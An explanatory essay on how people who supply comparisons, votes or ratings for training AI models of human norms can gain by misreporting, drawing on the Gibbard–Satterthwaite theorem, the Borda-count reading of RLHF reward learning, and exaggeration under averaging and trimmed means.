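# Strategic misreporting by people whose input trains AI models of human norms

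## How people's input becomes an AI's model of their norms

Companies that build AI systems must decide how their systems should behave on matters where people disagree, such as how freely a chatbot may describe violence or whether it should take sides in politics. Some companies ask people and use the answers in training. This produces a norm proxy, which is an AI model or procedure built from people's input and used in place of their judgement of how an AI should behave.

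People who know how their answers will be used can sometimes gain by answering falsely. The problem is much older than AI: voters abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning, and committee members rank a strong rival to their favourite last. Economists, political scientists and mathematicians have studied such behaviour for decades within social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into one decision.

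### Four routes from input to proxy

The most common way to model people's norms is to have them compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows a person, called a labeler, two outputs for the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each output y a score r(y), so that the scores match the labelers' choices as closely as possible. In the usual version, the probability that a labeler prefers y to z is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))), so the labeler is equally likely to choose either output if their scores are equal and almost certain to choose the higher-scoring one if the gap is wide. Further training pushes the language model towards outputs that score highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method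 assumes every labeler reflects a single true reward function, with some noise. When labelers really disagree, the fitting step still merges their preferences, in a way that is hard to inspect.

Another method turns votes into written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 US adults use the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The team combined the statements that had support across opinion groups into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. This kind of training needs few human comparisons because a language model, given a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the principles, picks the answer that better fits those principles in place of a human labeler.

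A developer can also model each person separately and then combine the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data included about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each. The method treats the value a voter puts on an outcome as a weighted sum of the outcome's features (the number, age and species of the victims) plus random error. It estimates each voter's weights, merges the voters' models into one summary model and uses that model to choose in new dilemmas.

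The remaining route starts with opinions that people write in their own words. A language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each person would rate each draft, so the drafts can be ranked by predicted support before anyone reads them. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, works roughly this way.

### What developers do with public input

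Only some of this process involves the public. AI companies routinely collect people's comparisons of model outputs for RLHF, which Conitzer and colleagues described in 2024 as the main method by which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google make their models controllable. But the people making the comparisons are mostly hired through platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and they judge outputs against criteria like "helpful" rather than being asked, as citizens, what the rules should be.

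In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, a model or a researcher drafted changes to the Spec, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company is still investing in this work and that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec since 2024. A broad set of people inside the company still gives final approval.

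Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the vote that Huang and colleagues describe, and Anthropic compared the resulting model with one trained on its own principles. Anthropic has since consulted people in other ways. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes may inform the constitution. In a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users told the company what they want from AI and what they fear about it. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team behind such studies uses what it learns to change Claude's behaviour.

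At both companies, public input in 2026 is advisory. Staff decide how it affects what the model learns, and they can discount a demand that looks inflated. This gives some protection against misreporting, but it is weak where reviewers see only totals or a model's summary of the input. Neither company reports combining models of individual members of the public, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, or having a language model draft agreements from the public's written opinions. For now, the evidence on those methods comes from research projects.

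### Strategic misreports and other kinds of bad data

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's input into one outcome, and a trained model counts as one. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate how much the rule matters with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

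The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Applied to the same rankings, one other well-known rule elects A and another elects B.

Suppose that, in the same example, two of the nine voters who like B best misreport their preferences by moving C from second place to last. C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with its 24. The two voters still prefer C to A, but they ranked C last to help B win.

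Their original rankings were sincere reports, meaning input that states what the participant prefers or believes, whatever its effect on the outcome. The altered rankings are strategic misreports, which depart from the participant's view to move the outcome closer to it. If the two voters agreed on the plan beforehand, they are also a bloc, a group of participants who coordinate their input. Coordination helps here because one of them acting alone would only have forced a tie between B and C. A bloc can also coordinate sincere reports, as when a campaign urges its supporters to turn out and say what they think.

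Exaggeration is misreporting one's view as stronger than it is, in the same direction. Someone asked to rate from 0 to 10 how freely a chatbot should write graphic scenes may want a 7 but answer 10. On a ballot that offers only "agree", "disagree" and "pass", the same person might vote "disagree" on a rule they are only unsure about.

People often give input that doesn't reflect their views without intending to. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists habit, fatigue, distraction and context alongside strategy as reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference. It gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. Such errors can bias a proxy badly, but they don't result from what the person wants the proxy to do. A participant who clicks through a survey to collect the fee isn't trying to influence the proxy either. This adds noise, which a developer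 can often catch with attention checks or minimum requirements. Huang and colleagues required people to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Strategic participants pass such tests easily because misreporting strategically requires attention.

Fake accounts are a separate problem from misreporting. A person who runs fifty of them gets their report counted fifty times, even though the report itself may be sincere. Identity checks address this duplication, but they don't stop a real person with one account from reporting dishonestly.

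Sincere extreme answers are the hardest to tell apart from strategic ones. In the data, a 10 from someone who wants a 10 looks exactly like a 10 from someone who wants a 7 and has inflated it, so a developer who trims extreme answers to stop exaggeration also trims the sincere ones. For example, the disagreements with the Model Spec in OpenAI's study clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People hold strong views on all of these, so a strong answer on them is not evidence of misreporting. To identify a misreport, a researcher needs something besides the answer, such as a separate measure of what the person thinks, or a comparison between people whose answers affect the outcome and people whose answers do not.

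### When people have a reason to misreport

A strategic motive requires that the participant care about the outcome and believe that the input affects it.

A chatbot's answer to a stranger doesn't directly affect the participant, so it isn't obvious why the participant would care about it. Much of social choice theory assumes that people care only about their own share. *Aggregation* contrasts these private preferences with "nosy" ones, which concern what happens to other people, and finds nosy preferences everywhere in AI: people do not want others to get instructions for building a bomb, to be deceived by a machine, or to see certain content at all. Someone with such preferences has a stake in the default behaviour of a system they may never use. A labeler who thinks only about the hourly rate does not, though pay can give them a different stake. The chapter notes that annotators may answer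 strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers will benefit them.

People's belief that their input matters depends largely on what organisers tell them. The invitation in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reads "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and the instructions on the voting page said plainly that the process would produce rules for training one. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to prepared prompts, and their rankings reached the Model Spec only through a model's comparison, a drafted amendment and a staff review. Even a participant who wanted to tilt the Spec would have struggled to predict the effect of a false ranking.

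People have a motive to misreport if they believe their answers will make a difference, whether or not they are right. One participant among a thousand usually has little influence, but answering a survey falsely takes very little effort, so a small perceived chance of making a difference may be enough. But many people dislike lying, and working out which lie would help takes some thought. The two voters in the Borda example had to guess that C was the rival to beat. Organisers could weaken the motive by telling participants less about how they will use the answers, but they would then be asking people to help set rules without telling them so.

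### Why a proxy raises the stakes

A norm proxy extends patterns in people's input to questions that nobody voted on, so false input can affect its answers to those questions too. In an ordinary referendum, by contrast, a false vote affects only the question on the ballot.

Suppose a voter in the Moral Machine system cares about pedestrians and also about saving as many lives as possible, but suspects that other voters will favour passengers. To compensate, the voter spares the pedestrians in every comparison, even when that kills more people. The model fitted to these choices puts almost all the weight on being a pedestrian and almost none on the number of victims. If the car later has to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting two, a comparison the voter never saw, the misreporting makes the model rate the two outcomes almost equally, although the voter would save the five without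 hesitation.

Voting at the end does not repair this. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the kind of summary model they use, most common voting rules would accept the same winner, the option to which the model assigns the highest mean utility. A false report therefore affects the result before the vote, by shifting the estimated weights. A single voter among 1.3 million barely shifts the summary model, but a bloc could shift it further, and so could many unconnected people who skew their answers in the same direction.

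Errors in written principles spread differently. Once a principle is in a constitution, a language model can apply it to as many pairs of answers as the developer wants. Anthropic reports that Claude uses its current constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. If exaggerated votes got a principle into such a constitution, that principle would affect every comparison made using the document. Developers are also relying more on models to apply principles to new situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

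These errors are also hard to notice because there is no vote on the later question to compare with the proxy's answer. The direct remedy is to go back and ask people, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants whose rankings prompted them.

How much developers should worry about strategic misreporting depends on three factual questions. The first is whether the aggregation rules they use give people an incentive to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any non-dictatorial rule that chooses a single winner from three or more possible outcomes sometimes rewards misreporting, but a trained reward model is not obviously a rule of that type. The second is whether people act on the incentive, given that each person has little influence and a good lie requires a lot of guesswork. The third is whether a different design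 can remove the incentive, and what the developer gives up by adopting it.

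## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves about learned aggregation

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A developer with such a rule could truthfully tell participants that sincere answers serve them best. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, shows that hardly any such rules exist. The theorem is usually taught as a result about elections, but Gibbard's version also covers systems that learn from comparisons, clicks or written opinions.

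### The theorem

Suppose a group must choose one option from a finite list. Each person ranks the options, and a voting rule picks a winner for every possible combination of rankings. A dictator is a person who always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, proved that under every rule with at least three possible winners and no dictator, there is at least one situation in which somebody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

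The theorem assumes that the rule uses no chance, that it always produces a single winner, and that people may rank the options in any order. As Endriss (2019) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, it requires only three possible winners, however many options are on the list. It therefore still applies when a company rejects most proposed principles in advance and the public's input decides among the three that remain.

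With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. A third option makes strategic misreporting possible because it lets people change how far apart they rank the other two.

### A false ranking that pays

Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting a ranking. With four options, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone is sincere, A beats B by 13 points to 12. If one of the two B supporters submits B, C, D, A instead, A loses two points and B wins by 12 to 11.

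| Rankings submitted | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sincere | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| One B supporter ranks A last | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| All five rank the rival of their favourite last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

The voter's false ballot ranks B above A, as the sincere one did. It changes only the positions of C and D, neither of which had any chance of winning.

The last row shows what happens if everyone tries this. The three A supporters submit the ranking A, C, D, B, and the two B supporters submit B, C, D, A. C wins, although all five prefer both A and B to C. Jean-Charles de Borda, the French mathematician after whom the method is named, knew about this weakness. Nisarg Shah's lecture slides on voting quote him as telling critics that the scheme was "intended only for honest men".

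### Why the proof leads to a dictator

Gibbard's proof relies on an older theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about methods that merge individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow imposed two conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y, and the group's order of x and y must depend only on how each person orders those two. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions.

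*Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) explains how Gibbard derives a group ranking of Arrow's kind from a strategyproof voting rule. To find the group's order of x and y, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between them, and puts all the other options below in one fixed order. The option that wins when the voting rule is applied to these altered ballots ranks higher in the group's order.

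The winner has to be x or y. Suppose x wins under some set of ballots, and people switch to the altered ballots one at a time. If one switch were the first to make a third option, z, win, the person who had just switched would have a ballot with x and y at the top, but could get x or y to win by going back to the old ballot. Someone whose true ranking matched the new ballot would then gain by misreporting, which a strategyproof rule does not allow.

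Similar reasoning shows that x wins if everyone prefers it to y, which is Arrow's first condition. His second condition holds because the altered ballots record only how each person orders x and y. A longer argument shows that the pairwise results form a ranking without cycles. Arrow's theorem then implies that the group ranking has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original voting rule.

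The Borda count has no dictator, so one of these steps must fail for it. It violates Arrow's second condition, because the result between A and B in the example depended on where one voter ranked C and D.

### Inputs other than ballots

Gibbard's result does not depend on people submitting rankings. He first proved it for what he called game forms, in which each person i chooses an action sᵢ from some set and a function g(s₁, …, sₙ) gives the outcome. An action is dominant for a person if it serves their preferences at least as well as any other action, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that if at least three outcomes are possible, and everyone has a dominant action for every set of preferences they might hold, one person is a dictator.

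A training process fits this description if the starting model, code, settings and random seed are fixed, because the same input from participants then always produces the same trained model. The actions might be comparisons, ratings, clicks or essays, and the outcomes are the models that could result. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could comment in their own words and a language model could convert the comments into partial rankings. That conversion would be part of g, and the theorem holds for any g.

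As Vlek explains, one has to specify separately from the game form which action honestly expresses each set of preferences. This is obvious for a ballot but a matter of interpretation for an essay. The theorem applies under any interpretation, provided the system has no dictator and can produce three or more outcomes. Whatever essay the developer treats as the sincere expression of each view, someone with some view will sometimes do better by writing a different one.

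The revelation principle, a basic result in the economics of incentives, shows why a cleverer interface cannot get around the theorem. Suppose an interface gave everyone a dominant action, whatever their preferences. A designer could then build a system in which people state their preferences and the software takes the matching dominant action for them. Stating one's true preferences would be dominant in that system, so it would be a strategyproof ballot. Apart from its exceptions, the theorem rules out such ballots, and therefore such interfaces.

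Even if a software agent votes strategically on each participant's behalf, a participant can still gain by lying to the agent. Suppose each of the five voters tells such an agent their ranking, and the agent submits a Borda ballot with the voter's favourite first and the favourite's main rival last. If all five are sincere, C wins, as in the last row of the table. But if one B supporter tells the agent that A is their favourite, A wins with 12 points to C's 10, which the B supporter prefers to a win for C.

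An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review research on voting rules that neural networks learn from data, and state that deep learning does not nullify the theorem. Training can, however, make profitable lies rarer or reduce the gain from them. One technique, originally developed for auctions, measures a participant's regret, which is the most they could gain by misreporting, given what the others report. Training then penalises rules with high regret. But measuring regret requires software to search for the best lie, and a weak search can miss it. An and Du report that rules trained this way can appear safe during training and fail when someone searches harder.

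### Rules that use chance

Training runs involve chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples, and chatbots choose their words partly at random. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, also studied rules that involve chance. These rules turn rankings into a lottery, which gives each option some probability of winning. A person gains from a false ranking if it produces a lottery with higher expected utility than the true ranking would. Expected utility is the sum of each option's value to that person multiplied by its probability.

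Some lotteries are strategyproof. One is random dictatorship, in which the group draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Flipping a coin to choose between these two procedures is also strategyproof. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules, each of which either ignores everybody except one person or limits the result to two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never select one that everyone ranks below some other option, the only strategyproof lotteries are random choices among dictators.

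Gibbard thought such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. A variant of the Borda example shows both their appeal and their drawback. It draws one voter and two options at random and adopts whichever option the voter ranks higher. An option's chance of winning is then proportional to its Borda score, so with sincere ballots A wins with probability 13/30, B with 12/30 and C with 5/30. If a B supporter ranks A last, A's chance falls by 2/30, but B's does not rise. The lost probability goes to C and D, which this voter likes less than A, so the lie leaves the voter worse off. The drawback is that even with sincere ballots, C wins one time in six, although everyone prefers both A and B to C.

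This comparison shows why the ordinary Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport. The option with the highest score wins outright, so a small change in the scores can change the entire result.

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the result from rankings to any finite sets of actions, so it also applies to clicks and text. A chatbot that chooses among several possible answers to a prompt in effect runs a lottery. If participants care about how likely each answer is, the process that sets those probabilities can be strategyproof only if it amounts to a mixture of the kind Gibbard described. Combining everyone's comparisons into one reward model and training the chatbot to score highly on it does not generally produce such a mixture.

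### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking of the options, which isn't true for some questions. If the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal point, choosing the median ideal point is strategyproof. How strict to make a single content filter might be such a question. A choice between whole constitutions that differ on a dozen principles probably isn't, because they can't be placed on a single line. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a different restriction, under which people's preferences are linear in the features of an outcome. Its main example of a strategyproof rule is still random dictatorship. Restricting preferences therefore helps only if the restriction is the right one and participants' real preferences satisfy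 it.

A more serious objection is that the theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying in at least one situation. A developer can ignore a lie that works in one situation out of a billion. For plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that a single voter can manipulate the result in at most about 1/√n of all possible combinations of n rankings. For a thousand voters, this limit is roughly 3%.

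Friedgut and colleagues then asked how rare manipulation can be under any rule with three options if each of the n voters is equally likely to hold any ranking. Suppose that turning the rule into one of the theorem's exceptions, a dictatorship or a two-option rule, would require changing the winner in at least a fraction ε of all cases. A random false ranking by a random voter then succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a constant. For rules that treat all options alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n, where C′ is another constant. For a given ε, the chance of success can therefore shrink as the group grows, but no faster than in proportion to 1/n.

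Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved a quantitative version of the theorem for any number of options, including for rules that favour some options over others. An AI developer that refuses certain outcomes from the start is using such a rule. The paper shows that, with k options, somebody can gain by misreporting in at least a fraction ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) of cases.

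For a consultation with 1,000 participants, three options and ε = 0.1, that number is about 10⁻³³⁴, which is too small to mean anything in practice. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. They established that the frequency of manipulable cases cannot fall exponentially as the numbers of voters and options grow. This refutes the hope that some clever rule makes manipulation vanish in large groups, but it gives no estimate of how often a participant in a real process could gain by misreporting.

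These figures assume random rankings, so the true risk may differ. Where 80% of participants agree on a principle, no individual's lie will change the result and the risk is lower, but it may be higher on a question that splits people evenly. The figures also cover only one person acting alone. With random rankings, the gap between the leading options is typically on the order of √n votes, so in a group of a thousand, a few dozen people who coordinate can often change the result, while one person rarely can.

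Even if a profitable lie exists, people may not be able to find it. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick constructed a voting rule under which finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so in a reasonable time in every case. Later work showed the same for the single transferable vote, which many real elections use. Friedgut and colleagues object that NP-hardness guarantees difficulty only in the worst case. A rule may be extremely hard to manipulate in a few cases and easy to manipulate in most others, and research on typical cases suggests that many rules are usually easy to manipulate.

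Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel proved a result for rules that have four or more options and treat them all alike. If a voter randomly reorders four neighbouring options on the ballot, the chance of producing a profitable lie does not shrink exponentially. Someone who can test ballots on the rule can therefore find a profitable lie by trial and error, without understanding how the rule works. The guaranteed chance is again tiny, and perhaps only a few voters can use the method. With three options, computation is no obstacle because there are only six rankings to try.

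For participants in AI training, lack of access is probably a bigger obstacle to strategic misreporting than computation. To test a false report, they would need the other participants' input and would have to rerun the training. Most also don't know which aggregation rule the developer uses. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people might not manipulate, and cites the reply that ignorance and stupidity of this sort are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

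However, a useful lie may require little knowledge. The B supporter in the Borda example doesn't need to know the scores. Ranking A last lowers A's points without changing B's, and the only risk is that it helps C or D win. Anyone confident that A and B are the front-runners can take that risk without knowing how close the race is. Not knowing the rule is a bigger obstacle to lying, because the same ballot might achieve nothing under a different rule. But once researchers work out which rule a standard training method follows, participants can learn it too.

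### Standard reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks the options exactly as a Borda count would, so RLHF approximately follows that rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains another proof of the ranking result.

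Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b in which people choose a. The Borda score of a, in the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, is the average of p(a, b) over all the options b, or in other words how often a beats a randomly chosen opponent. Leaving aside a small penalty on extreme scores, the best-fitting reward scores r satisfy this equation for every option a:

Σ_b 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

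The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a meets every option once, and the right side is the number a actually gets on average. Because a higher score always means more predicted wins, an option that wins more comparisons must have a higher score, so the scores rank the options in Borda order.

Suppose the five voters from the earlier example are labelers, A to D are four answers to a prompt, and each labeler compares every pair. With sincere labels, A wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 12, so A gets the highest reward. If one B supporter falsely picks C and D over A, A's wins fall to 11. The reward model then scores B highest, and further training favours B. That labeler still compared A and B sincerely, and three of the five labelers still prefer A to B. A developer who checked only the comparisons between A and B would find no false labels.

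Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labelers have an incentive to misreport, based on the long-known weakness of the Borda count, but they did not observe labelers misreporting. Their experiments do support their interpretation of preference learning as a Borda count. In one simulation, most options had the same value for everyone, while the rest were worth either a lot or nothing, depending on information hidden from the model. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the options' average value.

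That departure matters because a Borda count records the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the minority who need them. Those students cannot show in a comparison how much the information matters to them. But they can vote against answers that compete with the ones they need, even when the alternative is worse, so the method gives people with a strong and legitimate interest a reason to misreport.

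The proof requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that real training doesn't meet these conditions, because the developer sees only a sparse sample of comparisons and the reward model has to generalise across prompts and answers. *Aggregation* warns that showing labelers certain kinds of answers more often, such as long or controversial ones, changes the implicit voting rule. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to which way a false comparison pushes the scores, but it doesn't predict how far it pushes them in a particular system.

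Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the Borda reading fails when only one person labels each pair of answers, as is often the case in practice. They prove that with such data, an answer that beats every other in the recorded comparisons gets the highest score, which a Borda count does not guarantee. When several people label the same pair, a developer can get the same guarantee by replacing their labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes.

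The lie in the five-labeler example fails under the Copeland rule. A beats B by three votes to two and still beats C and D by four to one after the false labels, so A still wins. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the Copeland rule with any fixed way of breaking ties, because the rule has no dictator and more than two answers can win. Under some other set of preferences, then, a labeler will gain by reporting falsely. This is most likely in close contests and in cycles, where a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three labelers, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

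## Why averaging rewards exaggeration

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that somebody can sometimes gain from a false report, but it does not identify the person or the report. When the aggregation rule is an average, nearly everyone can gain, and the best report is usually the most extreme one allowed.

### The best response to an average

Suppose n people each report a number from 0 to 1 for how freely a chatbot may write graphic scenes, and the developer adopts the mean. Suppose also that everyone has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal point, or peak, and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

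A participant with peak p wants the mean to equal p. If the other reports add up to S, a report of s produces a mean of (s + S)/n. Setting this equal to p and solving for s gives the best response:

s = np − S

The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the participant reports 0 if this number is negative and 1 if it is above 1. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives a more general version for averages that give some people's reports more weight than others'.

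If m is the mean of the other reports, the same formula becomes s = p + (n − 1)(p − m). The participant's best report is therefore the sincere one, p, plus n − 1 times the difference between p and m. In a group of 101 whose other members average 0.50, someone who wants a result of 0.52 would need to report 2.52, so they report the maximum, 1. For the same reason, someone who wants 0.48 reports the minimum, 0. Only people whose peaks lie within 1/n of the others' mean have a reason to report anything in between.

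Exaggerating a report takes less knowledge than casting a false Borda ballot, which works only if the voter guesses the main rival correctly. In a large group, a participant only needs to know whether the mean of the others' reports is above or below their own peak. A wrong guess does little harm, because one report can move the mean by at most 1/n of the scale.

The ends of the scale also limit what one person can gain. Without them, a single participant could report 2.52 and get exactly the outcome they want. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) notes that one strategic user can move an average of unbounded vectors anywhere. On a bounded scale, exaggeration matters mainly when many people do it.

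### When everyone exaggerates

If everyone uses the best-response formula, each person's report depends on everyone else's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Renault and Trannoy show that averaging always has such an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same outcome. Everyone whose peak is above the outcome reports 1, because anyone reporting less could still pull the mean up, and everyone whose peak is below it reports 0, because anyone reporting more could still pull the mean down. Only someone whose peak equals the outcome may report anything else.

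Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, give an example with five people, whose peaks are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Sincere reports average 0.39. In equilibrium the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.40. The formula confirms that nobody wants to change:

| Peak p | Sum of the other four reports, S | 5p − S | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
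| 0.05 | 2 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

If all five start with sincere reports and each then calculates a best response to the other four, they arrive at these reports in just one step.

Even a participant who stays off the ends of the scale may be exaggerating. If five participants want the average to be 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, their equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. The person who wants 0.36 reports 0.8, which brings the average to exactly 0.36.

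In the first example, exaggeration hardly changes the outcome, so a developer who needs only the mean loses almost nothing. A developer who trains a model on the individual reports loses much more, although this is an inference from the example, because Louis and colleagues did not train any models. The true peaks are spread out, and three of the five people want something between 0.15 and 0.65. The reports show two camps, one that wants no graphic scenes and one that wants no limits, and their standard deviation is 0.49 instead of 0.31. A norm proxy fitted to the reports cannot distinguish the person who wants 0.25 from the one who wants 0.05. It would probably predict that nobody likes a compromise at 0.3, although one person wants something close to that.

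The risk is greatest for proxies that try to preserve differences between people. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent voters more accurately than their single summary model. A mixture fitted to exaggerated reports would reproduce the two camps, and checking that the overall average looks reasonable would not reveal the problem.

The outcome barely moved in the example because the exaggerations nearly cancelled. The three people on the low side lowered their reports by 0.45 in total, and the two on the high side raised theirs by 0.50. The outcome can move much more. Suppose half of a group wants 0 and the other half wants 0.5. Sincere reports average 0.25. In equilibrium the second half reports 1, which raises the mean to 0.5, exactly what they want. People who want 0 cannot exaggerate because they are already at the end of the scale, so strategic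 averaging favours people with moderate views over those whose true views are extreme.

Renault and Trannoy prove that in large groups with a sincere mean of μ, the equilibrium outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. They put the largest possible distortion at about 0.21. That is correct when μ is 0.5, but their bounds allow a distortion of 0.25 when μ is 0.25, as in the example just given. They also report that as groups grow, the outcome approaches the same limit whether or not people know each other's preferences.

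If the sincere mean is 0.5, the equilibrium under averaging stays between about 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median peak could be anywhere on the scale. Averaging can therefore produce a compromise in a polarised group even when everyone exaggerates, and Renault and Trannoy do not conclude that it is a bad rule.

Firms' behaviour under a French payroll tax for training fits the equilibrium prediction. Firms must pay the tax but may divide it among schools and training programmes, so each recipient's share is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Most firms, especially small ones, give everything to one institution, although a small firm may simply find it easier to make one payment.

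### Why discarding outliers does not help

The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". A common remedy is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Some sports score performances this way, and banks used a version of it to set the LIBOR interest rate.

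Trimming removes some of the incentive to exaggerate, but not all of it. Suppose the developer drops the highest and lowest of the five reports in the example. If everyone else reports sincerely, the participant who wants 0.05 gains nothing by reporting 0, because the developer discards that report either way. But the participant who wants 0.25 can still gain by reporting 0. The developer then discards the 0 and counts the 0.05 instead, which lowers the trimmed mean from 0.35 to 0.28, closer to the 0.25 that person wants.

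Louis and colleagues prove that this problem persists at every level of trimming below the maximum. With an odd number of participants, everyone whose peak is below the equilibrium outcome reports 0 and everyone whose peak is above it reports 1, unless the developer discards every report except the median, which is strategyproof.

The theorem uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no bloc can change its reports in a way that benefits all its members. Ordinary Nash equilibrium predicts almost nothing here. If all five people report 0.9, for example, the trimmed mean is 0.9 and nobody can change it alone, even if they would all prefer 0.2. The theorem's prediction is therefore most convincing where people with similar views can coordinate, or can each work out the same strategy.

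More trimming also moves the equilibrium outcome towards the median peak and away from the middle of the scale, or leaves it unchanged. In the five-person example, the outcome is 0.40 with no trimming, 0.33 when the developer drops one report at each end and 0.25 when it drops two. A developer who trims to get a moderate result may therefore get a less moderate one. The published version of the paper, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average participant's payoff but lowers that of the worst-off. In the example, the five distances between peak and outcome add up to 1.45 without trimming and 1.30 when only the median report is kept, but the largest distance grows from 0.45 to 0.60.

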